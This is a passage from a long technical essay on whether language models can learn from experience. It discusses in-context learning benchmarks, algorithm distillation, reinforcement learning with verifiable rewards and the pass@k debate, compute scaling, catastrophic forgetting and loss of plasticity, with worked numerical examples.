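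Another approach is to invent the new material. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge that was unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the syntax of a new programming language. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. A model without access to the contexts solved less than 1%. Models did worst, at 11.8%, in the category that required them to discover laws from experimental data or work within a simulated environment.

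Frozen models did learn something new from context, though they failed most of the time. Some failures are weak evidence about whether models can form concepts, because the models often ignored the context, and newer models may do better. The successes don't refute Byrnes either. A fictional legal system is mostly a new arrangement of courts, precedents and penalties, which the models already know about. The contexts also average only about 10,000 tokens, and a textbook is many times longer.

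### Algorithm Distillation

The most direct attempt to teach learning by imitation is Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many related tasks and saved everything it observed, did and received as reward. They then trained a transformer to minimise

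− Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where oₜ is the current observation, aₜ the action the recorded agent took, and hₜ₋₁ the earlier part of its history. Decision Transformer, described earlier, has a similar loss, but its sequences show an agent playing at roughly one level of skill. Here the history runs across many episodes, in order, while the agent gets better. A transformer that predicts its next action well has to take account of what the agent has learned so far.

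In the simplest environment, called Dark Room, an agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid, sees only its own position and has to find a hidden goal. In a harder version it has to find a hidden key and then a hidden door, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. In a third environment, the agent sees a three-dimensional pool through a camera and has to find a hidden platform. Laskin and colleagues tested the transformer on tasks it hadn't trained on. Its scores rose from episode to episode with its weights frozen, and it learned in fewer episodes than the algorithm it had imitated. The improvement depended on a context long enough to cover several episodes. Transformers trained only on recordings of experts generally didn't improve in this way.

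Byrnes thinks this line of research overstates its results. He argues that the training and test tasks are too simple and too similar and, more importantly, that researchers don't separate learning how to learn from learning the teacher's tricks. If you watch someone struggle with a puzzle for an hour and you then solve a similar one in five minutes, you may have learned how such puzzles work without becoming any better at learning.

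In the original paper, the transformer can't have memorised the goals, because the test goals were new. But it could have learned from the recorded agents to search the grid and then return to wherever a reward appeared. That is a real but narrow use of experience, to find out which of 81 known possibilities is true. The speed comparison is also a little unfair, because the original algorithm started each task from scratch, whereas the transformer had already been trained on many histories of agents exploring grids. Laskin and colleagues also got some of the extra speed by leaving episodes out of the recordings, which made the recorded agents seem to learn faster than they had.

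Byrnes proposed a better test, which is to stop recording the teacher before it reaches its best and see whether the student overtakes it. A defender of the research pointed him to *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (Kirsch and colleagues, 2023), where a chart shows the student far above a teacher that was doing no better than chance. Byrnes replied that the chart stops after 31 episodes and that the student had probably trained on much later ones, when the teacher was better. The defender looked again and agreed that the chart was inconclusive.

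Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues came closer in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023). Instead of recording a real learner, they imitated one with a policy whose actions were random at first and became less random over time. Even when the recordings ended before the policy played well, a model trained on them scored about twice as high as the best policy it had seen. But the model may not have been learning either. Suppose there are five possible actions, and the recorded policy takes the right one half the time and a random one otherwise. It then takes the right action 60% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. A model that always chose the most common action would play perfectly just by removing the noise.

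Later work has mostly tried to broaden the range of tasks:

- *Vintix* (2025) trained one model on 87 tasks from four domains, including simulated robot hands and industrial control. With practice it came close to its demonstrators on tasks from training, but it had much more trouble with entirely new ones.
- *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (2025) generated large numbers of small artificial environments at random. Its model, OmniRL, adapted to standard benchmark tasks that it hadn't trained on, which answers part of the complaint about similarity. Adapting to a wider range of tasks took longer, and the model handles only discrete observations and actions. It generally did no better than a competent ordinary algorithm trained on the task itself.
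- *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) replaced the transformer with a recurrent network that can read much longer histories. Byrnes points out that in the paper's leading chart, the student never does better than the teacher did within its context.

Byrnes concluded that in-context reinforcement learning has never been shown to exist "in the sense that matters", by which he meant that an agent with frozen weights works out something complicated that no recording showed it. These papers don't prove him wrong about that. But several of their agents do learn from experience in the ordinary sense, because their reward rises with practice in unfamiliar tasks while their weights stay frozen. Nobody has demonstrated in these agents the kind of long, cumulative improvement that made the deep Q network worth imitating.

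In a reply to Byrnes, a commenter reported training an LSTM to imitate a standard bandit algorithm for 50 choices and finding that it still worked up to the hundredth choice. This is encouraging but modest evidence about how far such learning extends, since the algorithm only has to keep a count and an average for each option.

### Errors that grow with time

Imitating someone is also harder than predicting them, because an imitator's mistakes change the situations it faces next. The transformer trains on situations its teacher got into. When it acts, one wrong move can put it in a situation the teacher never encountered, where it has no example to follow.

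Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured on situations from the teacher's own play, and that each bad step costs 1. In the worst case, the first mistake ruins every later step. A mistake at step t of T then costs T − t + 1, so the expected extra cost is at most about

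Σₜ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. Ross and Bagnell state the bound as εT². If mistakes could always be put right at once, the cost would be only εT. With ε = 0.0001, an imitator that can't recover loses about 0.5 over 100 steps and 50 over 1,000 steps, so a task 10 times as long costs it 100 times as much.

Growth with the square of T is a worst case. In many tasks a mistake does limited damage, and a language model can sometimes correct a wrong line it has written. The standard remedy is to let the imitator act, record the situations it gets into, and have the teacher specify what to do in them. This gives the imitator examples of recovery, and under suitable conditions the total error then grows only in proportion to T.

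Learning histories provide some of these examples without extra work, because a beginner often gets into trouble and the history records how it recovered. So a student that imitates learners should have less of this problem than one that imitates experts. But the histories end at some point. A student that kept going for years would reach situations that no teacher had been in, and small errors in how it updates its beliefs could build up in the same way.

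### Treating your own guess as evidence

The problem of copying an expert who knows the answer, which came up earlier with bandits, is harder to notice. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed it in *Shaking the foundations*. A version with two boxes shows how it works.

A prize is equally likely to be in the left or right box, and θ is its location. The recordings show experts who know θ and choose the correct box 99% of the time. After the choice, a sensor reports with 80% accuracy whether the chosen box contains the prize. The player may then keep that box or switch.

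A model trained on these recordings isn't told where the prize is, so at first it gives each box a probability of one half. Suppose it picks the left box and the sensor indicates that the box is empty. What probability should it now give each box?

| How the model treats its choice of the left box | Chance that the prize is on the left | Same chance after the sensor reports "empty" |
|---|---|---|
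| As an expert's choice: P(θ \| a) | 99% | 96% |
| As its own choice: P(θ \| do(a)) | 50% | 20% |

The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that the action was imposed from outside and wasn't a result of θ. By Bayes' rule, P(θ | a) is proportional to P(θ) P(a | θ), so an expert's choice of left is strong evidence for left. The model's choice was in effect a coin toss, so P(θ | do(a)) equals P(θ), or 50%.

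In the recordings, experts nearly always ignored the sensor when it reported "empty", and they were right to, because they had better information. A model that imitates them will do the same, and will win the prize about half the time. If it followed the sensor instead, it would win 80% of the time. More recordings of the same kind won't help, because the model already predicts the experts correctly.

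Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a delusion and recommend treating the model's own actions as interventions. The training scheme described earlier, in which the agent acts and the expert supplies only the targets, does this. OmniRL similarly separates the policy that acts in its training data from the better policy it learns to copy. A larger transformer trained on the original recordings would make the same mistake, so this limit comes from the data and the objective.

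It also gives a reason to prefer recordings of learners. A learner that starts with no information about θ has only its history to act on. If the student sees that whole history h, then P(a | θ, h) = P(a | h), and the teacher's action adds no information about θ. This equality can fail in Algorithm Distillation, where the context covers only the most recent episodes. The teacher's actions may then reflect things it learned earlier, and the student could again treat its own guesses as evidence about θ.

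Ordinary text is more like the expert recordings. Its writers usually knew things they didn't write down, and they rarely explained how they had learned what they knew. A model that continues such text may therefore write as confidently as if it had checked its claims. Developers can correct some of this by rewarding a model for the results of its own writing, which the next section discusses.

### New theorems and new concepts

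Byrnes gave another sign that models can't build new knowledge. Mathematicians seem to agree, he wrote, that language models haven't come up with useful new conceptual frameworks, despite their impressive results. A commenter pointed to a newly published system in which a language model writes formal proofs and a program called Lean checks every step, then accepts or rejects them. The commenter thought the system's success made a closed loop of models more plausible, but granted that it probably hadn't produced any useful new concepts. Byrnes replied that people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed, so the system's progress isn't quite like theirs.

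A proof that passes Lean's check shows only that the formal statement is true. Someone still has to check whether the statement expresses the intended claim and whether the result is new.

A model could prove many new theorems without contradicting Byrnes's remark, because mathematicians can prove a great deal with existing concepts. A better counterexample would be a model producing a concept that mathematicians found useful for their own problems, as they did with matrices. If the model formed the concept during training, that would cast doubt on Byrnes's view that a closed loop can't put new concepts into the weights. The concept would count against his claim about frozen weights only if the model worked it out in context and then built on it.

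## Does reinforcement learning after pretraining change the problem the model solves?

After pretraining, developers now train their leading models with a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the model's answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the results serve as the training signal. The model learns from text it wrote itself, so current frontier models no longer just predict recorded text.

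### How the training works

One round of training goes like this:

1. Take a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths question with a known result or a coding task with tests.
2. Have the current model write several answers, often 8 or 16, each with its reasoning.
3. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails.
4. Change the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.
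5. Repeat with other problems, using the updated model.

The objective is the average reward,

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x ∼ D and y ∼ π_θ(· | x)

where x is a problem from the training set D, y is an answer written by the model π_θ, and r is the reward. In a widely used version called GRPO, the optimiser compares each answer with the others in its group. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

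where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Each answer then pushes the weights in the direction Aᵢ ∇log π_θ(yᵢ | x). Next-token training also follows the gradient of a log-probability, but there people wrote the text and every token counts equally.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens on the problems where the model most needs to learn something new.

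### What is left of Sutton's argument

Two of Sutton's premises fail during this training, because the checker responds to the model's own outputs, though very briefly, and its response makes some of them right and others wrong. Developers freeze the weights again before release, so his premise that the model doesn't change when something unexpected happens in use still holds.

Reinforcement learning changes the objective, and during training it also changes the problem, because the model has to find out by trial which answers succeed. The architecture stays the same. But the new problem is still narrower than the one Sutton describes. In the simplest setup, an episode ends with the answer, and nothing the model does on one problem affects the next problem it gets, whereas an employee's mistake on Monday can change what she has to deal with on Tuesday.

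### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it choose more often from answers that pretraining had already made possible. Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

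pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on the easier one from 30% to 90% but lowers it on the harder one from 2% to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 56% |

Training has nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but with 128 attempts the original model solves far more.

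In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. They ran similar comparisons for programming and for maths problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the maths benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

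Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the whole curve, so the base network could evidently learn more than it did from reinforcement learning.

They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, and took this as evidence that the base model could already produce them. This evidence seems weaker to me than the pass@k results, because the check covered two problems and averaged over all the tokens in an answer.

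If a 1,000-token answer depends on one step that the base model would take only once in 1,000 tries, that step changes the average by less than 1%.

The argument also depends on limiting k because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Without a limit, we would also have to say that self-play in Go only selected from moves that an untrained network could already make. The important question is whether training makes a practically unreachable answer likely.

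### Replies to the pass@k result

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. They counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning sound. On this measure, a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model trained by reinforcement learning beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

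Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the crossover. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest questions it solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. On a harder competition exam, they found one for 5 of 6. The crossover also appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

Another reply is that the training runs were too short or the tasks too familiar. ProRL (Liu et al., 2025) trained a model for longer on a wider mix of tasks and reported that it could then solve a larger set of problems. The gains were mainly on tasks where the base model had been weak, such as puzzles with two-dimensional figures made of letters.

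Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest case of a new ability in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted a Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming notation for it, so pretraining data couldn't have contained the solutions. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass/fail reward didn't help, because there were no successes to reinforce. Rewarding the fraction of tests that a program passed helped at first, but progress then stalled with almost no complete solutions.

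Training succeeded when it started with partial credit and then switched to pass/fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it ended up solving all of them. The network was the same throughout, so it had failed earlier because training hadn't found a solution, not because the network couldn't represent one. However, people had to design the partial credit, and it isn't available for many real tasks.

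Cai and colleagues found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to a few of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Since part of the improvement came from imitating a teacher, the result is better evidence of how to get past a lack of successes than of what a model can discover by trial and error alone.

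### Evidence from 2026

Newer results are still mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports another crossover: a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model gained 2.1 points at pass@1, but its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-weight model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. Reinforcement learning raised the share of test problems it solved within 256 attempts from 85.7% to 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model didn't, and failed on only one that the starting model had solved.

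Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, saw both outcomes in one 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model that they trained on 48,000 maths problems. Its pass@1024 fell on most maths benchmarks but rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

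They then sorted the model's solutions by strategy, for example exhaustive search or algebraic simplification. Across 16 answers to each question, the base model used 3.24 strategies on average and the trained model 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been new or just rare. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model with a fixed list of strategies, changing how often the model picks each one can raise or lower pass@k. A rise in pass@k therefore doesn't show that the model has invented a strategy.

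Yang (2026) is more sceptical in *What Outcome RL Buys*. He compared 20 released models with the models they started from and divided each gain in accuracy into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. With tight limits, most of the change came from finishing. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. For ProRL v2, a later version of the model cited as evidence of expansion, the whole gain on physics came from finishing when the token limit matched the one used in training.

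Yang's starting models had already learned to write long reasoning, often by distillation from stronger models, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add. But his results suggest that a higher benchmark score is poor evidence of new knowledge unless researchers also give the original model enough tokens to finish its answers.

### How selection can produce a new ability

The two sides may be describing the same process at different scales. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with n consecutive steps. If a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets them all right with probability pⁿ. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the success rate on a five-step problem from 0.24% to 17%. On a ten-step problem, the expected number of attempts per success falls from about 170,000 to 35.

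Wang and colleagues tested this with invented systems of algebra. They trained models only on single operations and then gave them problems with two to five operations. The models' accuracy on single steps correlated strongly with their accuracy on whole problems (0.69 to 0.96). The base model could sometimes do each step, but it could almost never complete a long chain of them.

So the strict claim that reinforcement learning only selects among steps the base model already takes is less interesting than it sounds, because selecting better steps can produce solutions that the base model would not have produced in a million attempts. Selection doesn't help when the base model never takes a necessary step, or when no reward shows that the step was useful. Most published runs seem to have improved abilities that the model already had but used unreliably, while Sun's experiment shows that a better-designed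 reward can do more than that.

### Returns to more computing power

Reinforcement learning began as a small addition to pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of it, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. To measure what more would bring, they spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and fitted the curve

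R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the success rate on held-out problems, C the compute spent, R₀ the starting success rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B the steepness. With B = 1, a run reaches 50% of the possible gain at C_mid, 91% with ten times as much compute, and 99% with a hundred times as much.

For a model with 8 billion weights, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The performance ceiling depended on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The ceiling also depended on the model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger model matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. So the ceiling isn't a fixed property of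 reinforcement learning. Each fit holds the training problems constant, so some of the ceiling may reflect a shortage of new problems.

Those held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues nearly doubled the compute of their own runs to test predictions on other kinds of task. The predictions held up well in maths but were less reliable in coding and planning.

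Toby Ord of Oxford University made a much more pessimistic estimate in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), using OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models. On AIME, a maths competition, letting a model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

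Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times as much thinking brings a similar improvement. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, so it would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to get the same improvement. Developers could afford the early increases because they were spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning at first, but once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5.

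The figure of a million is a rough guess. It relies on a few charts, mostly for one exam, and if the figure of 1,000 is wrong by a factor of 10, the result is wrong by a factor of 100. It also assumes that methods stay the same, but Khatri's group found that they matter a good deal. Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information a reward carries when it comes at the end of a long task. That explanation is still sound, and Patel also accepts it.

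### Tasks that a model can't practise thousands of times

A method that needs so many attempts works only on tasks that are easy to attempt many times. In June 2026, Patel asked in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* why models had improved much more slowly at using a computer than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether someone has ordered the right item from a website. He argued that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents repeating the same purchase.

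Developers can build imitation websites, and Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once models can build good ones themselves. (He also gives other reasons for the slow progress so far, including a lack of training data with images, so it isn't strong evidence for his theory.) But nobody can copy an election, a court case or a new company. The result may take years, and no one can rerun events with one decision changed to see whether it mattered. Patel argues that a model has to learn a lot from little experience to become good at such things.

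This objection is about the learning procedure and the data. A different architecture that needed as many attempts would have the same trouble with elections. Patel's argument would favour a new architecture only if that architecture learned from far fewer attempts.

Patel describes the AI companies as betting that they can avoid the problem. If they train a model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments, it may acquire general skills such as planning, recovering from mistakes and figuring out unfamiliar situations. It could then learn a new job within a session, with its weights frozen. Training would still be extremely inefficient, but developers would only have to do it once for a model that is used billions of times. If new employees need six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context.

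Some evidence suggests that skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over to other kinds of task. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 maths problems. The model's score on a set of programming problems rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, and its score on a benchmark of open-ended requests rose from 26.5 to 64.2. Its score on graduate-level science questions stayed at 43.4%. Part of the improvement may come from learning to give complete answers in the expected form, which untuned base models often fail to do.

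Sun and colleagues tested transfer using programs that simulate bouncing balls. Trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and combine skills they had learned separately, but they still did badly when a problem required a qualitatively different approach. Cheng's group found that the same maths training helped one model and harmed another on many unrelated tasks. Patel calls it an open question whether far more environments would produce a general learner. He doubts it partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that models may get worse on contexts longer than those they trained on, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

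### Rewarding improvement across attempts

These experiments test whether a skill transfers to new problems. For the companies' bet to succeed, the ability to learn must transfer, and pass@k can't measure whether it does, because the model makes each attempt without seeing the earlier ones.

Suppose a lock has ten possible codes. A model that guesses at random each time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of opening it within ten attempts, while a model that remembers which codes have failed always opens it by the tenth. Both succeed 10% of the time on the first attempt, so training that rewards single attempts doesn't favor the model that remembers.

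A developer could reward it by keeping earlier attempts and their results in the context and maximising the total reward over N attempts at the same task:

J(θ) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N ]

where rₙ is the reward for attempt n. An early attempt that fails but reveals something useful can now earn credit for later successes. The model therefore has a reason to experiment, and to use what it finds out. Mikulik and colleagues trained the bandit agents described earlier in much this way, by rewarding them over a whole series of choices.

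Training on long coding tasks already rewards some learning from experience. An agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries again earns its reward only if the final version works, so training favours agents that use the error message well. Yue and colleagues suggested that a lack of such repeated interaction might be one reason the models they studied had gained no new abilities.

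Learning to fix a bug within an hour is still very different from learning a job over six months. To train a model directly for the longer kind of learning, a developer would need tasks in which what the model learns in the first month helps it in the sixth, and would have to run each task many times, which raises Patel's problem again. Training on short tasks might produce a way of learning that also works over long ones, but Byrnes's argument about frozen weights would still apply.

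## What goes wrong when a network's weights keep changing, and does size help?

A developer could keep updating a deployed model's weights, instead of freezing them, by running the same optimiser that first trained it. But this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses old abilities, and loss of plasticity, in which it loses the ability to learn new ones. A system that learns for years has to avoid both.

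### How new learning overwrites old

The smallest useful example has two tasks that share one weight, w. For task A, the network outputs w, and the right answer is 1. For task B, it outputs w + v, where v is a second weight that A doesn't use, and the right answer is 0. Setting w = 1 and v = −1 gets both tasks right.

Suppose the network learns A first, reaching w = 1 with v still at 0. Training then switches to B, where the output is 1 and should be 0. Lowering either weight reduces the error equally, so gradient descent lowers both and stops at w = 0.5, v = −0.5. The network now gets B right, but its answer for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5 because the gradient reflects only the error on the current examples, none of which came from A.

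If training keeps alternating between A and B, the remaining error halves each round and the weights approach 1 and −1. Those weights solve both tasks, but training on A and then B only once didn't reach them. Without v, both outputs would equal w, and no training schedule could get both tasks right. Forgetting can therefore come from the learning procedure or from having too few weights.

### Knowledge that only seems to have gone

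A network's accuracy can fall even when it still has the knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

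After this training, the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions, and it scored 96% on the other half. The retraining didn't include the answers to that second half, so the model must still have had them stored. Freezing the bottom layers while the model learned new material raised its final accuracy on a sequence of tasks from 11% to 44% without using any old data.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how a network can lose access to facts it still stores. In one of their experiments, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. The new answers all came from one part of the vocabulary, so the early updates pushed every internal representation in the same direction, towards those answers. The old facts kept their positions relative to each other,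 but the output layer could no longer pick out the right answers. Once the network had learned the new facts individually, the shared shift hindered it, and training undid the shift. Smaller changes to individual facts kept accumulating and caused the lasting loss.

The recovery depended partly on the architecture. In a simplified two-layer model, the collapse was permanent without a normalisation layer, which rescales each representation to a fixed length. The recovery also depended on the data, because new answers spread over the whole vocabulary produced only slow, steady forgetting.

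### Replaying the past

The standard way to protect old knowledge is replay, which means mixing old examples with the new ones. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that replaying just 1–5% of the original data can effectively reduce forgetting.

Language models don't even need the original data, because a model trained to predict text can also generate text like its training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used this to make models produce their own replay. Before teaching a model something new, they froze a copy and sampled text from it. They then minimised

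L = L_new + λ L_replay

where L_new is the next-token loss on the new data, L_replay penalises changes to the model's predictions on the sampled text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model with 2 million weights learned four simple tasks in turn, such as adding and sorting digits. Ordinary training wiped out the earlier tasks, while self-generated replay preserved them completely. It also nearly eliminated forgetting when they taught a chat model with a billion weights to write code in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. So next-token prediction, which Sutton considers the wrong problem, provides a useful tool for continual learning.

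Replay stops working when the network is full. Marek and colleagues estimate that modern transformers can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. They pretrained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight. Even with replay, it couldn't get better at Spanish without getting worse at English, whereas a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could. The first model was like the network without v.

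Larger models forget less. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes several studies in which forgetting fell with size, and in which pretrained networks forgot less than networks starting from random weights. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen adds that developers train language models in a series of very different stages, which wouldn't work if forgetting and loss of plasticity were severe. That is a good argument against the idea that any new training ruins a network. But learning from a few stages that engineers have carefully arranged is much easier than learning for years from whatever data arrives.

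### A step size for every weight

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He would have the network learn a separate step size for each weight, which controls how far each update moves that weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. In the two-task example, if v had ten times the step size of w, learning B would lower w by only 0.09, leaving the answer for A at 0.91.

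Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, whose authors include Sutton, describe how his 1992 algorithm IDBD learns step sizes. For each weight wᵢ with input xᵢ, it computes

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ
αᵢ = exp(βᵢ)
wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

where δ is the prediction error, αᵢ the step size, hᵢ a fading record of recent changes to the weight, and θ a constant that controls how fast step sizes change. If recent updates have moved a weight in a consistent direction, its steps were too small, and the algorithm enlarges them. If the updates keep reversing, it shrinks them.

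Degris and colleagues tested this on a linear problem with 20 weights. The correct value was always zero for 15 of them, and switched between 1 and −1 from time to time for the other 5. IDBD learned small step sizes for the 15 and large ones for the 5, and did as well as a version given the best step sizes in advance. The optimiser Adam gave all 20 the same step size because it adjusts for the size of the gradients, which was the same for every input.

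IDBD is far from a cure for forgetting in language models. The tests used linear regression, and the best value of θ shifted by five orders of magnitude when the target weights changed from 0.1 to 10. IDBD could also make forgetting worse. During a long run of task B, every update pushes w the same way, so the algorithm would increase w's step size and the network would forget A faster. It would learn to protect w only if examples of A came back before its record of recent changes had faded. Sutton may have a better version in mind, but he hasn't shown that it works at scale.

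### Networks that stop learning

Forgetting would matter less if a network could always relearn what it had lost. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that standard networks can also lose the ability to learn. They paired up ImageNet categories to make a long sequence of tasks, so a network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling scores would mean the network was learning less well.

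On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen to about that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or below it with some step sizes. Dohare and colleagues saw this pattern with many architectures and optimisers.

They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has also been used on language models. The robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although nothing in its environment had changed. This is a problem for learning from experience, because the data an agent learns from changes as its behavior improves.

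Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. In a common type of network, a unit that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient, so further training can't revive it. Weights also tended to grow, and a step of 0.01 is a much smaller relative change to a weight of 10 than to a weight of 0.1.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. The algorithm keeps a running score u for each hidden unit,

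u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 |h| Σₖ |wₖ|

where h is the unit's output and the wₖ are its outgoing weights. A low score means that the unit contributes little to the next layer. Every so often the algorithm replaces the lowest-scoring unit with a new one, which has random incoming weights. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already computes, and the algorithm can't replace it again until it has had time to become useful. Replacements are rare. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units got a new unit about once every 200 updates.

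With this change, the networks kept learning well over 5,000 ImageNet tasks, and the simulated robot kept improving. Dohare and colleagues conclude that a network needs a continuing source of randomness to keep learning indefinitely. That seems a little too strong, because a penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, also kept performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty worked less well for the robot, whose network's weights became too small for it to settle on good behaviour.

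None of this shows that continual backpropagation prevents forgetting. The ImageNet experiment never retested old tasks, and in another image experiment the networks kept training on the old categories.

### Plasticity loss in language models

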